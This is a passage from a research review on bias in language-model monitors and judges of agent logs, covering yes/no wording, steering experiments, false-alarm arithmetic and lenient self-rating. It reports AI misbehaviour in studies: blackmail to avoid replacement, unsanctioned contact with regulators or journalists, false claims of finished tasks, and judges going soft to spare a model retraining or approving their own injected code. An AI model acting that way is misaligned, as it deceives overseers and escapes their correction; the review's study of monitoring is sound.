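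Negative questions such as "Isn't this log safe?" are best avoided because people and models vary in how they interpret a plain "yes" to them. When Huang and colleagues asked such questions, the opening "yes" or "no", interpreted by a fixed rule, contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31% of replies, compared with 3% for ordinary questions.

The simplest remedy is to let the overseer state its verdict in its own words and have another model classify it. Huang tried this with the dilemmas. Two classifying models both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they always agreed on which side those answers took. The decisions also correlated with the models' numerical ratings, typically at 0.87.

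### Negative verdicts without the word "no"

Some experiments suggest a lean towards negative content. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models play survey respondents and judge 213 news headlines. The models either rated each headline from 1 to 6 or chose between two answers. Ratings of 4 to 6 counted as positive.

| How the models answered | Headlines judged positive |
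|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Choosing K or L, with the meanings swapped half the time | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

The last two rows show a strong preference for the word "no", since the same headlines seemed much more positive when "no" was the positive answer. That preference can't explain the drop from 39.9% to 24.6%, because K and L have no negative meaning. When forced to choose, the models seem to have put many lukewarm headlines in the negative group. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the two yes-or-no questions average 41.3%, almost exactly the result from the scale, so reversing the question reveals no extra negativity.

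The models also judged 210 statements of opinion, such as that Thanksgiving should move to another date. They supported 74.5% of the statements when rating them from 0 to 10, but only 60.7% when answering "yes" or "no". When 1 and 0 replaced the words, support was 65.7% or 58.7%, depending on which number meant support, so the word "no" explains little of the drop. However, a rating of 6 counted as support, and a model that politely rates an idea 6 but would reject it in a yes-or-no vote would produce the same pattern. An organisation that replaces an overseer's severity scale with a yes-or-no question should therefore expect a different number of flags, even if the model and the logs stay the same.

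*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share people's tendency to agree with survey questions. Five models answered 3,394 English questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence is a definition (A) or isn't (B). When the options changed from A and B to "yes" and "no", answers equivalent to B rose by 31% to 203%. Braun reports a preference for "no" regardless of what it means, but the counts suggest something else.

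Braun also asked "Do you disagree?" and found more "no" answers in four of the five models. That comparison uses the number of B answers as its baseline, although "no" to this question means A. Compared with the number of A answers, "no" became rarer in all five models. The reversed-question check gives the same result:

| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
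| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 22% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 51% |

A preference for "no" would push the average above 50%. GPT-4o is almost exactly balanced, and the other four lean towards "yes", as people do. B, the judgement that a description doesn't fit, rose under both wordings. Even that may not be a negative lean, because the original version always listed A before B, and the models may have favoured whichever came first.

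Negation can also have little to do with bad news. People tend to use it when someone defies a stereotype, for example by calling a boxer "not rough" instead of "gentle". *The Negation Bias in Large Language Models* (Wang, Sommerauer and Bloem, 2025) tested eight models for this habit by comparing how improbable each model rated negated and plain sentences. The habit appeared in models that generate text word by word, as chatbots do, but not in encoder models, which are built to analyse text. Models can evidently pick up subtle habits of wording from human writing. But since phrases like "not rough" aren't critical, counting negations would be a poor way to measure how negative an overseer's reports are.

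The evidence that models prefer the word "no" is much stronger than the evidence that they lean towards negative content. The preference for "no" appears in the work of Song, Cheung, Huang and their colleagues, and in Lu and colleagues' reversed questions about headlines. Only Lu and colleagues' tests with letters and numbers point to a lean towards negative content, and those tests cover headlines and opinions, not harm.

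## How good and bad news are processed inside the network

A model's answers show how it responds to bad news, but not the internal steps that lead to the response. In open models, researchers can study those steps by reading and changing the numbers inside the network. One recent experiment using this approach found that bad news has its main effect in early layers and good news much later. This doesn't establish negativity bias, because the measurement has problems and even a perfect one would show where the model processes bad news, not how much weight the model gives it.

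### Layers, directions and patches

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, often thousands long. Each layer adds to the numbers in every list, based partly on the lists for earlier words. After the last layer, the model uses the final word's list to predict what comes next. Researchers call these numbers activations.

A list of numbers gives a position in space, just as two numbers give a position on a map. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and at some layer messages about good news averaged (3, 1) while messages about bad news averaged (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0), a direction that runs from bad to good. Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the model's lists while it processes other text. If adding it makes the reply to a neutral message warmer and subtracting it makes the reply colder, then the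 direction affects what the model does.

Activation patching copies activity from one text to another. Take two messages, "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today" and "I just received an email about my PhD program today". A researcher runs the model on the rejection and saves the activations, then runs it on the neutral message but swaps in the saved activations for one word at one layer. If the model becomes less likely to reply "congratulations", the copied activity carried information about the rejection that later layers used. Repeating this for every word and layer gives a map of where the information is. (Copying a whole layer at once would not give a map, because the later layers would then do just what they did with the rejection, whichever layer the researcher chose.)

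### One line from bad to good

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families represent sentiment largely along one direction, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. When they removed this direction, a model classifying film reviews lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Swapping only the activity along this direction between a positive and a negative review flipped the classification 53.5% of the time.

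They also saw the models' response to a word change from layer to layer. In "You never fail", the activity at "fail" started out negative and became positive a few layers later, once the model had combined it with "never". The most reassuring line in the agent's log reports that the system *refused* the request, and a tool that read only the early layers might count that line as more bad news.

A single direction, though, captures only part of how models represent the difference between good and bad news. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write good-outcome and bad-outcome versions of 221 events, in several tones and for several audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between the internal representations of good and bad versions pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone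 or audience. But in a typical individual pair, this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference. The rest depended partly on how the text was written, so pushing a model along the shared direction changes only part of what separates good news from bad.

Neither result shows whether the two halves of the line matter equally. Temperature is also measured on a single scale, but cooling a plant by ten degrees may harm it more than warming it by ten degrees.

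### Bad news early, good news late

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, used the PhD messages and others like them on three post-trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. There were 100 situations from academic life, careers and personal life, each with a good, a bad and a neutral version. The score came from the probabilities the model gave to possible next words:

score = average log-probability of positive words − average log-probability of negative words

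The positive words include "congratulations" and "thrilled". Because the score is logarithmic, a rise of 2.7 means that typical positive words became about 15 times as likely relative to the negative ones. The good message should score higher than the neutral one, and the bad message should score lower. Venkatesh counts a flip when a model gets both right for the same situation.

| Model | Good message scored higher | Bad message scored lower | Flip |
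|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 88% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 89% | 95% | 85% |

The flip test is meant to rule out a model that reacts only to the topic. Venkatesh compares the rates with a chance level of 50%, but a model that guessed would get both answers right only 25% of the time. A model that reacted only to the topic would hardly ever get both right, because the good and bad messages share their topic. The test therefore rules out topic detection more firmly than Venkatesh suggests. However, the flip rates add little to the other two columns, because they are almost exactly the product of those columns. The test also doesn't show whether a model understood the outcome or just recognised the word "rejected".

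Venkatesh's main finding came from using patching to find the layer where copying the activity had the largest effect for each message. That layer was 14% to 27% of the way through the model for bad news and 53% to 66% for good news, or roughly layers 4 to 8 and layers 15 to 18 in a 28-layer model. The difference was far too large to be chance, and it held separately for academic and personal messages in all three models, though less clearly for career messages.

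Venkatesh then extracted a good-news direction at the good-news peak and added it to 50 neutral sentences, such as one about borrowing a library book. This raised the score for 92% to 100% of the sentences, depending on the model. Subtracting the direction lowered the score for 70% to 84%. Adding or subtracting the direction can therefore make the models' replies warmer or colder.

### What the early peak might be

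Venkatesh compares the early peak to the way people and animals react faster to threats than to rewards, but also suggests a simpler explanation. Words like "rejected" and "failed" may be easy to recognise on their own, while good news may take more context to understand. One of the situations shows how to separate these explanations, because its bad message says that a biopsy "came back positive" and its good one says that it was benign. If bad news still peaked early in many messages like this, where the key word usually sounds good, easily recognised words could not explain the early peak.

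A more basic problem is that Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the "maximum patch effect", where the patch effect is the change in score. Bad news should *lower* the score. Suppose copying the rejection changes the score by +0.3 at layer 4, −1 at layer 10 and −4 at layer 18. Ignoring sign, the largest change is at layer 18, where the rejection has its real effect. With signs included, the maximum is at layer 4, where copying slightly disturbed the model and happened to raise the score. A signed maximum could therefore produce an early peak for bad news even if the model processed it late.

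The paper doesn't specify which version Venkatesh used, and the evidence conflicts. It calls the peak effect a "magnitude", which suggests that the sign was ignored. Larger peak effects also went with more negative scores for bad news (rank correlations of −0.49 to −0.68), as expected if it was. But the maps of individual messages show positive changes in bright colours and negative ones in dark colours, and their captions describe bad news as "activity" in the early layers. If "activity" refers to the bright cells, those cells mark places where copying bad news made the reply warmer. Recalculating the peaks for bad news with the largest *drop* in score would settle the question.

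The steering results cast more doubt on the early peak. Venkatesh also extracted a bad-news direction at the bad-news peak. Adding it should have made replies colder, but it did roughly the opposite in the Llama model and had a weak effect in the two Qwen models. We would expect this if the peak was in the wrong place. Another possible reason for these results is that Venkatesh took the direction from the last word of each message, and information about a rejection may not have reached that word so early in the network.

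The score also depends on the words chosen for it. Of the six default "negative" words, only "sorry" is negative. The others are "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary" and "received", so the score mostly compares congratulations with indifference. Venkatesh repeated the scoring, but not the patching, with two other sets of words, one with negative words like "unfortunately" and "sadly" and the other with words like "failed" and "denied". The table shows how far good and bad news moved the average score from its value for the neutral message.

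| Model | Default words | "Unfortunately" set | "Failed" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +2.74, −3.49 | +2.41, −5.15 | +3.01, −5.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +4.82, −3.96 | +3.11, −9.15 | +4.98, −7.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +6.95, −9.16 | +6.25, −20.19 | +8.06, −15.20 |

With truly negative words, bad news moved the score 1.5 to 3.2 times as far as good news did. This looks more like a negativity bias than the layer results do, although it concerns the model's replies, not its internal processing. But some of the neutral messages are already mildly good news, so bad news is a bigger change from them than good news is. One is "My contract renewal came through this week", and another is about finishing a long hiking trail. Words like "unfortunately" may also be very improbable after a neutral message, so their log-probability has a lot of room to rise.

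Even if bad news peaks early, it could affect the verdict no more than good news does.

### An equal push in each direction

Better evidence of an internal bias would come from pushing a model equally far towards good and towards bad, and finding that the bad push moves its judgement further. For an overseer, the judgement could be the probability that a log contains a problem. It is best to convert this probability to log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), because a probability of 5% can rise by 95 points but fall by only 5. The asymmetry is then:

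asymmetry = (rise in log-odds after the bad push) − (fall in log-odds after the good push)

Suppose an overseer gives a borderline log a 50% chance of containing a problem. A push towards bad raises this to 80%, and an equal push towards good lowers it to 35%. The first push raises the log-odds by 1.39 and the second lowers them by 0.62, so the push towards bad has the larger effect, with an asymmetry of 0.77. If the push towards good had lowered the probability to 20%, the asymmetry would be zero.

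Both pushes must also leave the model working normally. If the bad push breaks the model and the good one doesn't, their effects will differ for reasons unrelated to how the model weighs evidence. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), text steered towards joy scored 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, while text steered towards anger scored 2.43. About 40% of the recognisable words in the anger text were swear words. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that, at the highest strength, 84% to 94% of outputs fell outside the normal range when the push was towards negative emotion, compared with 29% to 71% when it changed only how intense the emotion was.

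The pushes should be no larger than the differences that real logs produce, and researchers should compare them with equally large pushes in random directions. No published experiment meets all these conditions for a model that judges logs, but three come close enough to be useful.

### Emotion directions in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also occur in neutral text.

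The resulting directions respond to meaning as well as to single words. In one test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made no clear difference in the early layers but increased activity along the "terrified" direction in later layers. The higher dose makes the message bad news, though none of its words are negative. One example can't refute Venkatesh's result, but it fits the idea that early layers respond to words and later ones to the situation they describe.

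In the experiment that came closest to comparing positive and negative steering at equal strength, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering equally strongly towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time before steering, it would choose it about 77% of the time after steering towards "blissful" and 15% after steering towards "hostile".

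Pushing the model toward hostility shifted its choices more than pushing it toward bliss did. But hostility and bliss are separate directions, not opposites, so another pair might give a different result. A fairer comparison would add and subtract the same direction.

The specific emotion also mattered more than whether it was good or bad. In a test where an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it did so 22% of the time without steering. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. But steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. An overseer's internal state might likewise affect its verdicts in ways that depend on more than how good or bad that state is.

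*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a reply to this work, objects that these patterns change the model's output without reorganising its attention, motivation and speed of decision the way emotions do in animals. A pattern called "fear" could still distort an overseer's verdicts, whether or not it closely resembles human fear.

### Fear and damaged buildings

The experiment most like an overseer's task involves earthquake inspection. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that describes photographs of a building and then rates it green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. On a test set of 65 buildings, the model gave a red rating to only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and to none of the others. Zhou derived a fear direction from emotional photographs, after filtering out any that showed damaged buildings or disasters, and added it while the model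 ran.

| Steering | Unsafe buildings rated red | Other buildings rated red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 37 | 0 of 28 |
| Fear added | 28 of 37 | 10 of 28 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 of 37 | 0 of 28 |

Adding fear made the model catch far more unsafe buildings, but it also caused ten false alarms. The model became slightly worse at telling unsafe buildings from the rest, so the main effect was to lower its threshold for calling a building unsafe. A random change of the same size had no significant effect on how many unsafe buildings it caught.

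The experiment can't show which push was stronger, because the answer depends on the scale used. Adding fear raised the share of unsafe buildings caught by 49 percentage points, while subtracting it lowered the share by only 27, to zero, where it could fall no further. In log-odds, with a standard correction for the zero, the rise is about 2.1 and the fall about 3.4. Zhou also recorded the probability the model gave to each colour, and comparing those for individual buildings would avoid most of this problem.

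A happiness direction at the same nominal strength changed almost nothing. Fear has an obvious connection with danger that happiness lacks, so the result may be about threat and not about bad news in general. Sadness would have been a useful comparison because it is negative but has less to do with danger. However, every strength of it that Zhou tried made the model unusable on the original photographs.

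Nearly all of the effect arose while the model was describing the photographs. When Zhou steered only that stage, red ratings for unsafe buildings rose 94% as much as with steering throughout. Steering only the later stage, where the model chose a rating from a fixed description, produced about 6% of the full rise. If the same holds for text, an overseer that summarises a log and then judges the summary might make most of its errors in the summary, and checking its final reasoning would not reveal them.

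### Which states a model removes

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, came closest to equal and opposite pushes by steering models along the same direction at the same strength with opposite signs. In their main experiment, models wrote about two made-up places with names like "Zone K7". The researchers steered the model while it processed the passages about one place, then turned the steering off and asked which place it preferred to continue in. In five of the seven open models, positive steering made the steered place more attractive and negative steering made it less attractive. The effect held even when the visible text was identical, because the model's stored activations still differed.

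In the three models tested, steering moved the models' choices about as much when the passages described a visit by someone called Maya as when they described the models' own visits. This is relevant to an overseer, which reads about what other agents did.

The clearest asymmetry appeared when Berg and Kaiser gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool that cancelled the steering. The model used it on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, 4% to 5% under positive steering, and about 7% under random steering. Steering of equal strength had very unequal effects, but this is weak evidence of a negativity bias because the rate could rise by up to 93 points from the random-steering level and fall by only 7. The model could also see its own text, so it may have been reacting to gloomy passages it had just written. Cancelling an unpleasant state is also quite different from exaggerating the evidence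 in a log.

### Before and after post-training

Venkatesh tested no base models, so we can't tell from those results whether pretraining or post-training produced the difference in depth. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion-related activity in Sonnet 4.5 and its base model just before each began its reply to a user. The overall pattern was similar, but post-training had increased activity along directions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced it along "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". A more sombre assistant doesn't necessarily judge more harshly, and the drop in spitefulness suggests that post-training mainly made the model more restrained.

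They used the same directions for both models, and *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) points out that they assumed, without measuring it, that post-training had left those directions unchanged. Evidence from other models suggests that the assumption is reasonable:

- Berg and Kaiser found that the direction from bad to good was nearly identical at every stage of OLMo-2-32B's training.
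- *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found no significant change in how emotion directions relate to one another, in tests its authors had registered in advance.
- In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), researchers could detect emotional content about equally well in the base and post-trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Grief, terror and rage formed tighter groups than ecstasy and amazement did, which may make bad events easier to recognise but doesn't show that they count for more.

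In OLMo-2-32B's base version, the hidden steering along the direction had almost no effect on which place the model chose. The effect grew mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The model seems to learn to tell good from bad in pretraining and to act on the difference in post-training. If other models learn this way too, a base model could look balanced in a steering test simply because it makes little use of the direction.

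An equal push could also miss a bias that arises earlier, while the model is reading. In the matched logs about a nightly job, for example, the slowdown might move an overseer's activations twice as far along the direction as the speed-up does, even if equal pushes along that direction change its verdict by equal amounts. Researchers would need to measure both how far each log moves the activations and how much that movement changes the verdict, because a bias in either could make the overseer too harsh.

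## False alarms and missed cases in model-based monitoring

A monitor that raises too many false alarms may have too low a threshold, or it may give incriminating evidence more weight than it deserves. The flags can look much the same, but raising the threshold fixes only the first problem, because overweighted evidence puts the cases in the wrong order. Models tested as judges and moderators also make many errors in the opposite direction, such as approving work they should have rejected.

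### Low thresholds and overweighted evidence

Suppose one log in 1,000 contains a real problem, so the odds are 1 to 999 before anyone reads it. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by a factor, which is how many times likelier that evidence is in a log with a problem than in one without. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and *The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) calls the logarithm of such a factor the weight of evidence. For a monitor that may treat good and bad evidence differently, the sum is:

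log odds after reading = log prior odds + w × log(incriminating factor) − log(exculpatory factor)

An unbiased monitor has a w of 1, and a w above 1 is negativity bias. (The economist Grether proposed a similar rule in 1980, with separate weights for the prior odds and the evidence, as *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) explains.)

Suppose the log shows an attempt to open a password file, which multiplies the odds by 100, and then a harmless explanation for it, which divides them by 10. The odds become 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. With a w of 1.5, the incriminating factor counts as 1,000 instead of 100, and the probability rises to about 9%.

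A second log shows why this is worse than a low threshold. It contains a milder warning sign, with a factor of 20, and nothing that explains it.

| Log | Correct probability | Probability with w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Password attempt with a harmless explanation | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Milder sign with no explanation | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The second log is twice as likely to contain a problem, but the biased monitor ranks it lower. Any threshold that flags only one log will therefore flag the wrong one. A monitor with a low threshold and a w of 1 would flag both logs, perhaps unnecessarily, but it would rank them correctly.

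Researchers need to measure separately how much weight a monitor gives incriminating and exculpatory evidence, because the final probability alone doesn't reveal the bias. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model it tested changed its estimates too little in response to evidence. If a monitor gave incriminating evidence a weight of 0.6 and exculpatory evidence 0.4, it would give the password log a probability of about 0.6%, which is below the correct figure even though the monitor favours incriminating evidence.

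### Worsening patients, improving patients and criminal cases

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, came close to doing this with hospital records. A small model, Qwen3-8B, estimated the chance that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Zeng and Zhang kept the model's earlier assessment fixed and made the patient's breathing measurements better or worse to three different degrees.

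| Strength of the change | Worsening raised the estimate by | Improvement lowered it by | Asymmetry, adjusted for room to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | −0.03 |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | 0.06 |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | 0.16 |

The last column divides each change by how far the estimate could have moved in that direction. A positive number means a stronger response to worsening. After this adjustment, the bias disappears for subtle changes but remains for larger ones.

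Adjusting for the room each estimate has to rise or fall may even hide some of the bias. If a model weighs good and bad evidence equally and starts at 10%, evidence that changes the odds by a factor of 10 would either raise its estimate to 53%, which is 47% of the way to 100%, or lower it to 1%, which is 89% of the way to zero. After the adjustment, a balanced model should therefore seem to react more to improvement when its estimates are low. Zeng and Zhang found the opposite for strong changes, with the largest asymmetry (0.32) among patients whose earlier estimates were lowest.

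The main doubt is whether the changes were equally strong evidence. A sharp fall in blood oxygen might be better evidence that a patient needs a ventilator than an equal rise is that the patient doesn't, and the model would then be right to respond more to the fall. The model was also very poor at the task. It gave a higher estimate to a patient who needed a ventilator than to one who didn't only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is still the most direct evidence that a model overweights bad news when it estimates a risk, but it comes from one small model.

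The order of evidence in a criminal case affects how guilty the defendant is judged to be. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and asked for a guilt rating from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's average rating was 3.5 when the exonerating part came last and 4.8 when the incriminating part came last. GPT-5.2's averages were 4.8 and 5.0, a smaller difference than between people's averages of 4.5 and 5.4.

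Bessis and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o for a provisional rating after the first part of the evidence raised its final rating in both orders, by 0.7 and 1.3 points, even though the evidence was the same. This differs from favouring whatever came last, which is not a negativity bias. In GPT-5.2, a provisional rating raised the final one by 0.3 points when the incriminating part came last and made almost no difference otherwise. The ratings of an overseer that gives a verdict after each section of a long log might rise in the same way. Instructions to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect but did not remove it.

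### When real problems are rare

Most flags from even an unbiased monitor will be false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose an organisation is choosing between two monitors to check 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain a real problem.

| | Calmer monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real problems caught | 90% | 95% |
| Share of harmless transcripts flagged | 2% | 4% |
| Real problems caught | 90 | 95 |
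| False alarms | 1,998 | 3,996 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.3% | 2.3% |

A high share of false alarms does not by itself show that a monitor is biased. The calmer monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless transcripts, yet about 96% of its flags are false alarms, because there are 999 harmless transcripts for every bad one. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with working out this effect for intrusion detection systems. It also cites measurements from one large security operation, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

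Whether a flag is worthwhile depends on what the errors cost. If a transcript has a probability *p* of containing a problem, flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm on average, and ignoring it costs *p* × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs $20 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs $980, the threshold for flagging a log should be a 2% probability of a real problem. The correct probability for the password log is 1%, so it should pass. The biased monitor would flag it because it assigns a probability of 9%, and the operator would probably blame the threshold instead of the biased estimate.

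The stricter of the two monitors catches five more problems and raises 1,998 more false alarms, or about 400 for each extra catch. By the same reasoning, it is worth using only if a miss costs more than about 400 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $20 and a miss costs $980, the ratio is only 49, so the stricter monitor isn't worth using. At ten minutes per false alarm, each extra catch takes about 67 hours of reviewing. Many organisations would spend that time to stop a theft of customer records, but few would spend it to catch an agent that skipped a test.

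### Caution added by both the model and the operator

The cost rule fails if the model and the operator both adjust for the harm of a miss. Suppose the prompt includes a warning that misses are very harmful, and the monitor multiplies its odds by 49, the ratio of $980 to $20. A log with a true probability of 2% now scores 50%. The operator, who has already used the same ratio to set the threshold, still flags every log that scores above 2%.

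Together they flag any transcript with a true probability of a problem above about 0.04%, as if a miss were 2,401 times (49 × 49) as bad as a false alarm. In the example with 100,000 transcripts, the average transcript has a 0.1% chance of containing a problem, so the organisation would flag a transcript with no evidence either way.

It is safer to ask the monitor only for a probability and let the operator weigh false alarms against missed cases. If the monitor inflates all its odds by the same factor, the cases are still in the right order, so the operator can correct the estimates by comparing past ones with what reviewers found.

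Telling a judge about the consequences of its verdict can also make it too lenient. *Context Over Content* collected 18,240 judgements from three models on 1,520 responses, changing only a sentence about the verdict's consequences. The judges softened their verdicts when told that low scores would cause the developers to retrain the model being judged, even though this has no bearing on whether a response is harmful.

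### Alarming words in harmless text

A guard model is a language model that developers train to flag harmful text. XSTest, a common test of these models, uses harmless requests that contain frightening words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill" in a question about ending a computer process. The paper's guard model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless requests, and a later model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.0%. Guard models can evidently learn not to flag a request because of a single word. But a 4% rate produced 3,996 false alarms in the example above, and routine software logs often contain words like "kill" and "abort".

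Some of these errors are debatable. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its guard model misclassified figurative phrases such as "burn it down", but also that many of its supposed false alarms were requests about covert poisoning or planned theft that the benchmark had labelled safe. Training a model to match those labels would teach it to miss real problems.

Models do much worse when the meaning of a word depends on who is using it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or reclaimed it to express pride or friendship. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post and almost every insulting one. The test is partly unfair because WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, but no system agreed reliably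 with the community members. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, scores across all posts ran from −0.10 to 0.30.

Chance and Chang's results for another guard model, ShieldGemma, look more like a change of threshold. They added a sentence to its instructions saying that reclaimed slurs did not break the rules. The model's average estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed posts, but also by 6 points for insulting ones. Its score for recognising reclaimed posts (F1, which penalises both kinds of error) rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to lower estimates in general and warn that more real insults would get through. But the estimates fell about twice as far for reclaimed posts, so the added sentence may also have helped the model tell the two apart a little better.

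Over-flagging of this kind may show only that models rely too much on single words, even though it looks like negativity bias. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sorted the errors of commercial moderation services into types. The services flagged some harmless comments that criticized someone else's hateful remark, and missed some hateful comments phrased in positive terms. If pleasant words cause misses just as alarming words cause false alarms, the models may well give good and bad evidence equal weight. A fair test would compare error rates on equal numbers of harmful texts in cheerful language and harmless texts in frightening language.

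A false alarm does more harm if the model can act on it. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) gave 12 models access to email and asked them to summarise and log confidential company documents, half of which revealed serious wrongdoing. The models contacted outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, in 13.0% of runs with wrongdoing and 2.8% of runs without it. At those rates, if one document in 100 revealed wrongdoing, over 95% of the outside contacts would concern documents that revealed no wrongdoing. Some of the contacts may have been clumsy uses of the email tool rather than accusations, and the rates varied widely between models.

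### Judges that approve too much

When models judge the quality of work, they mostly err towards approval. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judge one another's feedback. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy was still high because few comments were invalid.

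Jain and colleagues then tried a stricter rule, under which any four of the 14 judges could reject a comment. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. In a batch of 1,000 comments, the stricter rule would catch about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and reject about 42 valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harshest single judge, would catch about 40 and wrongly reject 150.

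These judges may be less generous than they seem. A judge that fails to notice a mistake will approve the work however strict its threshold is. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested whether models could spot agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. It measured how often a judge found a false claim more suspicious than a true one, which does not depend on the threshold. On simulated customer-service tasks, no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. Simple classifiers based on word distinctiveness scored 0.83 and found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge for the same amount of human reviewing. Making the judges stricter would mostly have added false alarms.

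Judges are often especially lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of code and other actions. The models rated the same actions both in the conversation where they had produced them and in a fresh one.

In one test on code, a model judging patches in a new conversation ranked a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch later in the conversation where it wrote it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Self-rating made the model more lenient, especially toward broken patches, so raising the standard for all patches would not fully correct the problem. In another test, self-rating made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Extra reasoning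 did not consistently help.

Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The effect depended on the action appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Khullar and colleagues also found that the effect often disappeared when another model had written the code. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' mistakes could therefore miss the problem.

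A fresh conversation helps less when the judge prefers its own writing style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer reduced this preference by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. But on one set of questions, *UDA* (2025) found that some models underrated their own answers by up to 38% relative to other judges, while others overrated theirs by up to 90%. *Play Favorites* (2025) adds that a model's high score for its own work may be deserved, so a test needs human ratings for comparison. According to Khullar and colleagues, that study also found that judges favour models from their own family. An organisation that uses one company's models as both agents and overseers should check for this.

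### What earlier verdicts do to later ones

Another risk comes from judging many cases in one conversation. Temkit's experiment, which made 84,088 calls to models, seemed to show that earlier verdicts pull the next one towards the majority answer, 1.52 times as strongly after a mostly negative history. The paper's own formula implies something else:

bias score = share of target answers after the history − share of target answers in a fresh conversation

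The target answer is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after a mostly-"no" or balanced history. A negative score means the target answer became less common.

| Earlier verdicts | Target answer | Average score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
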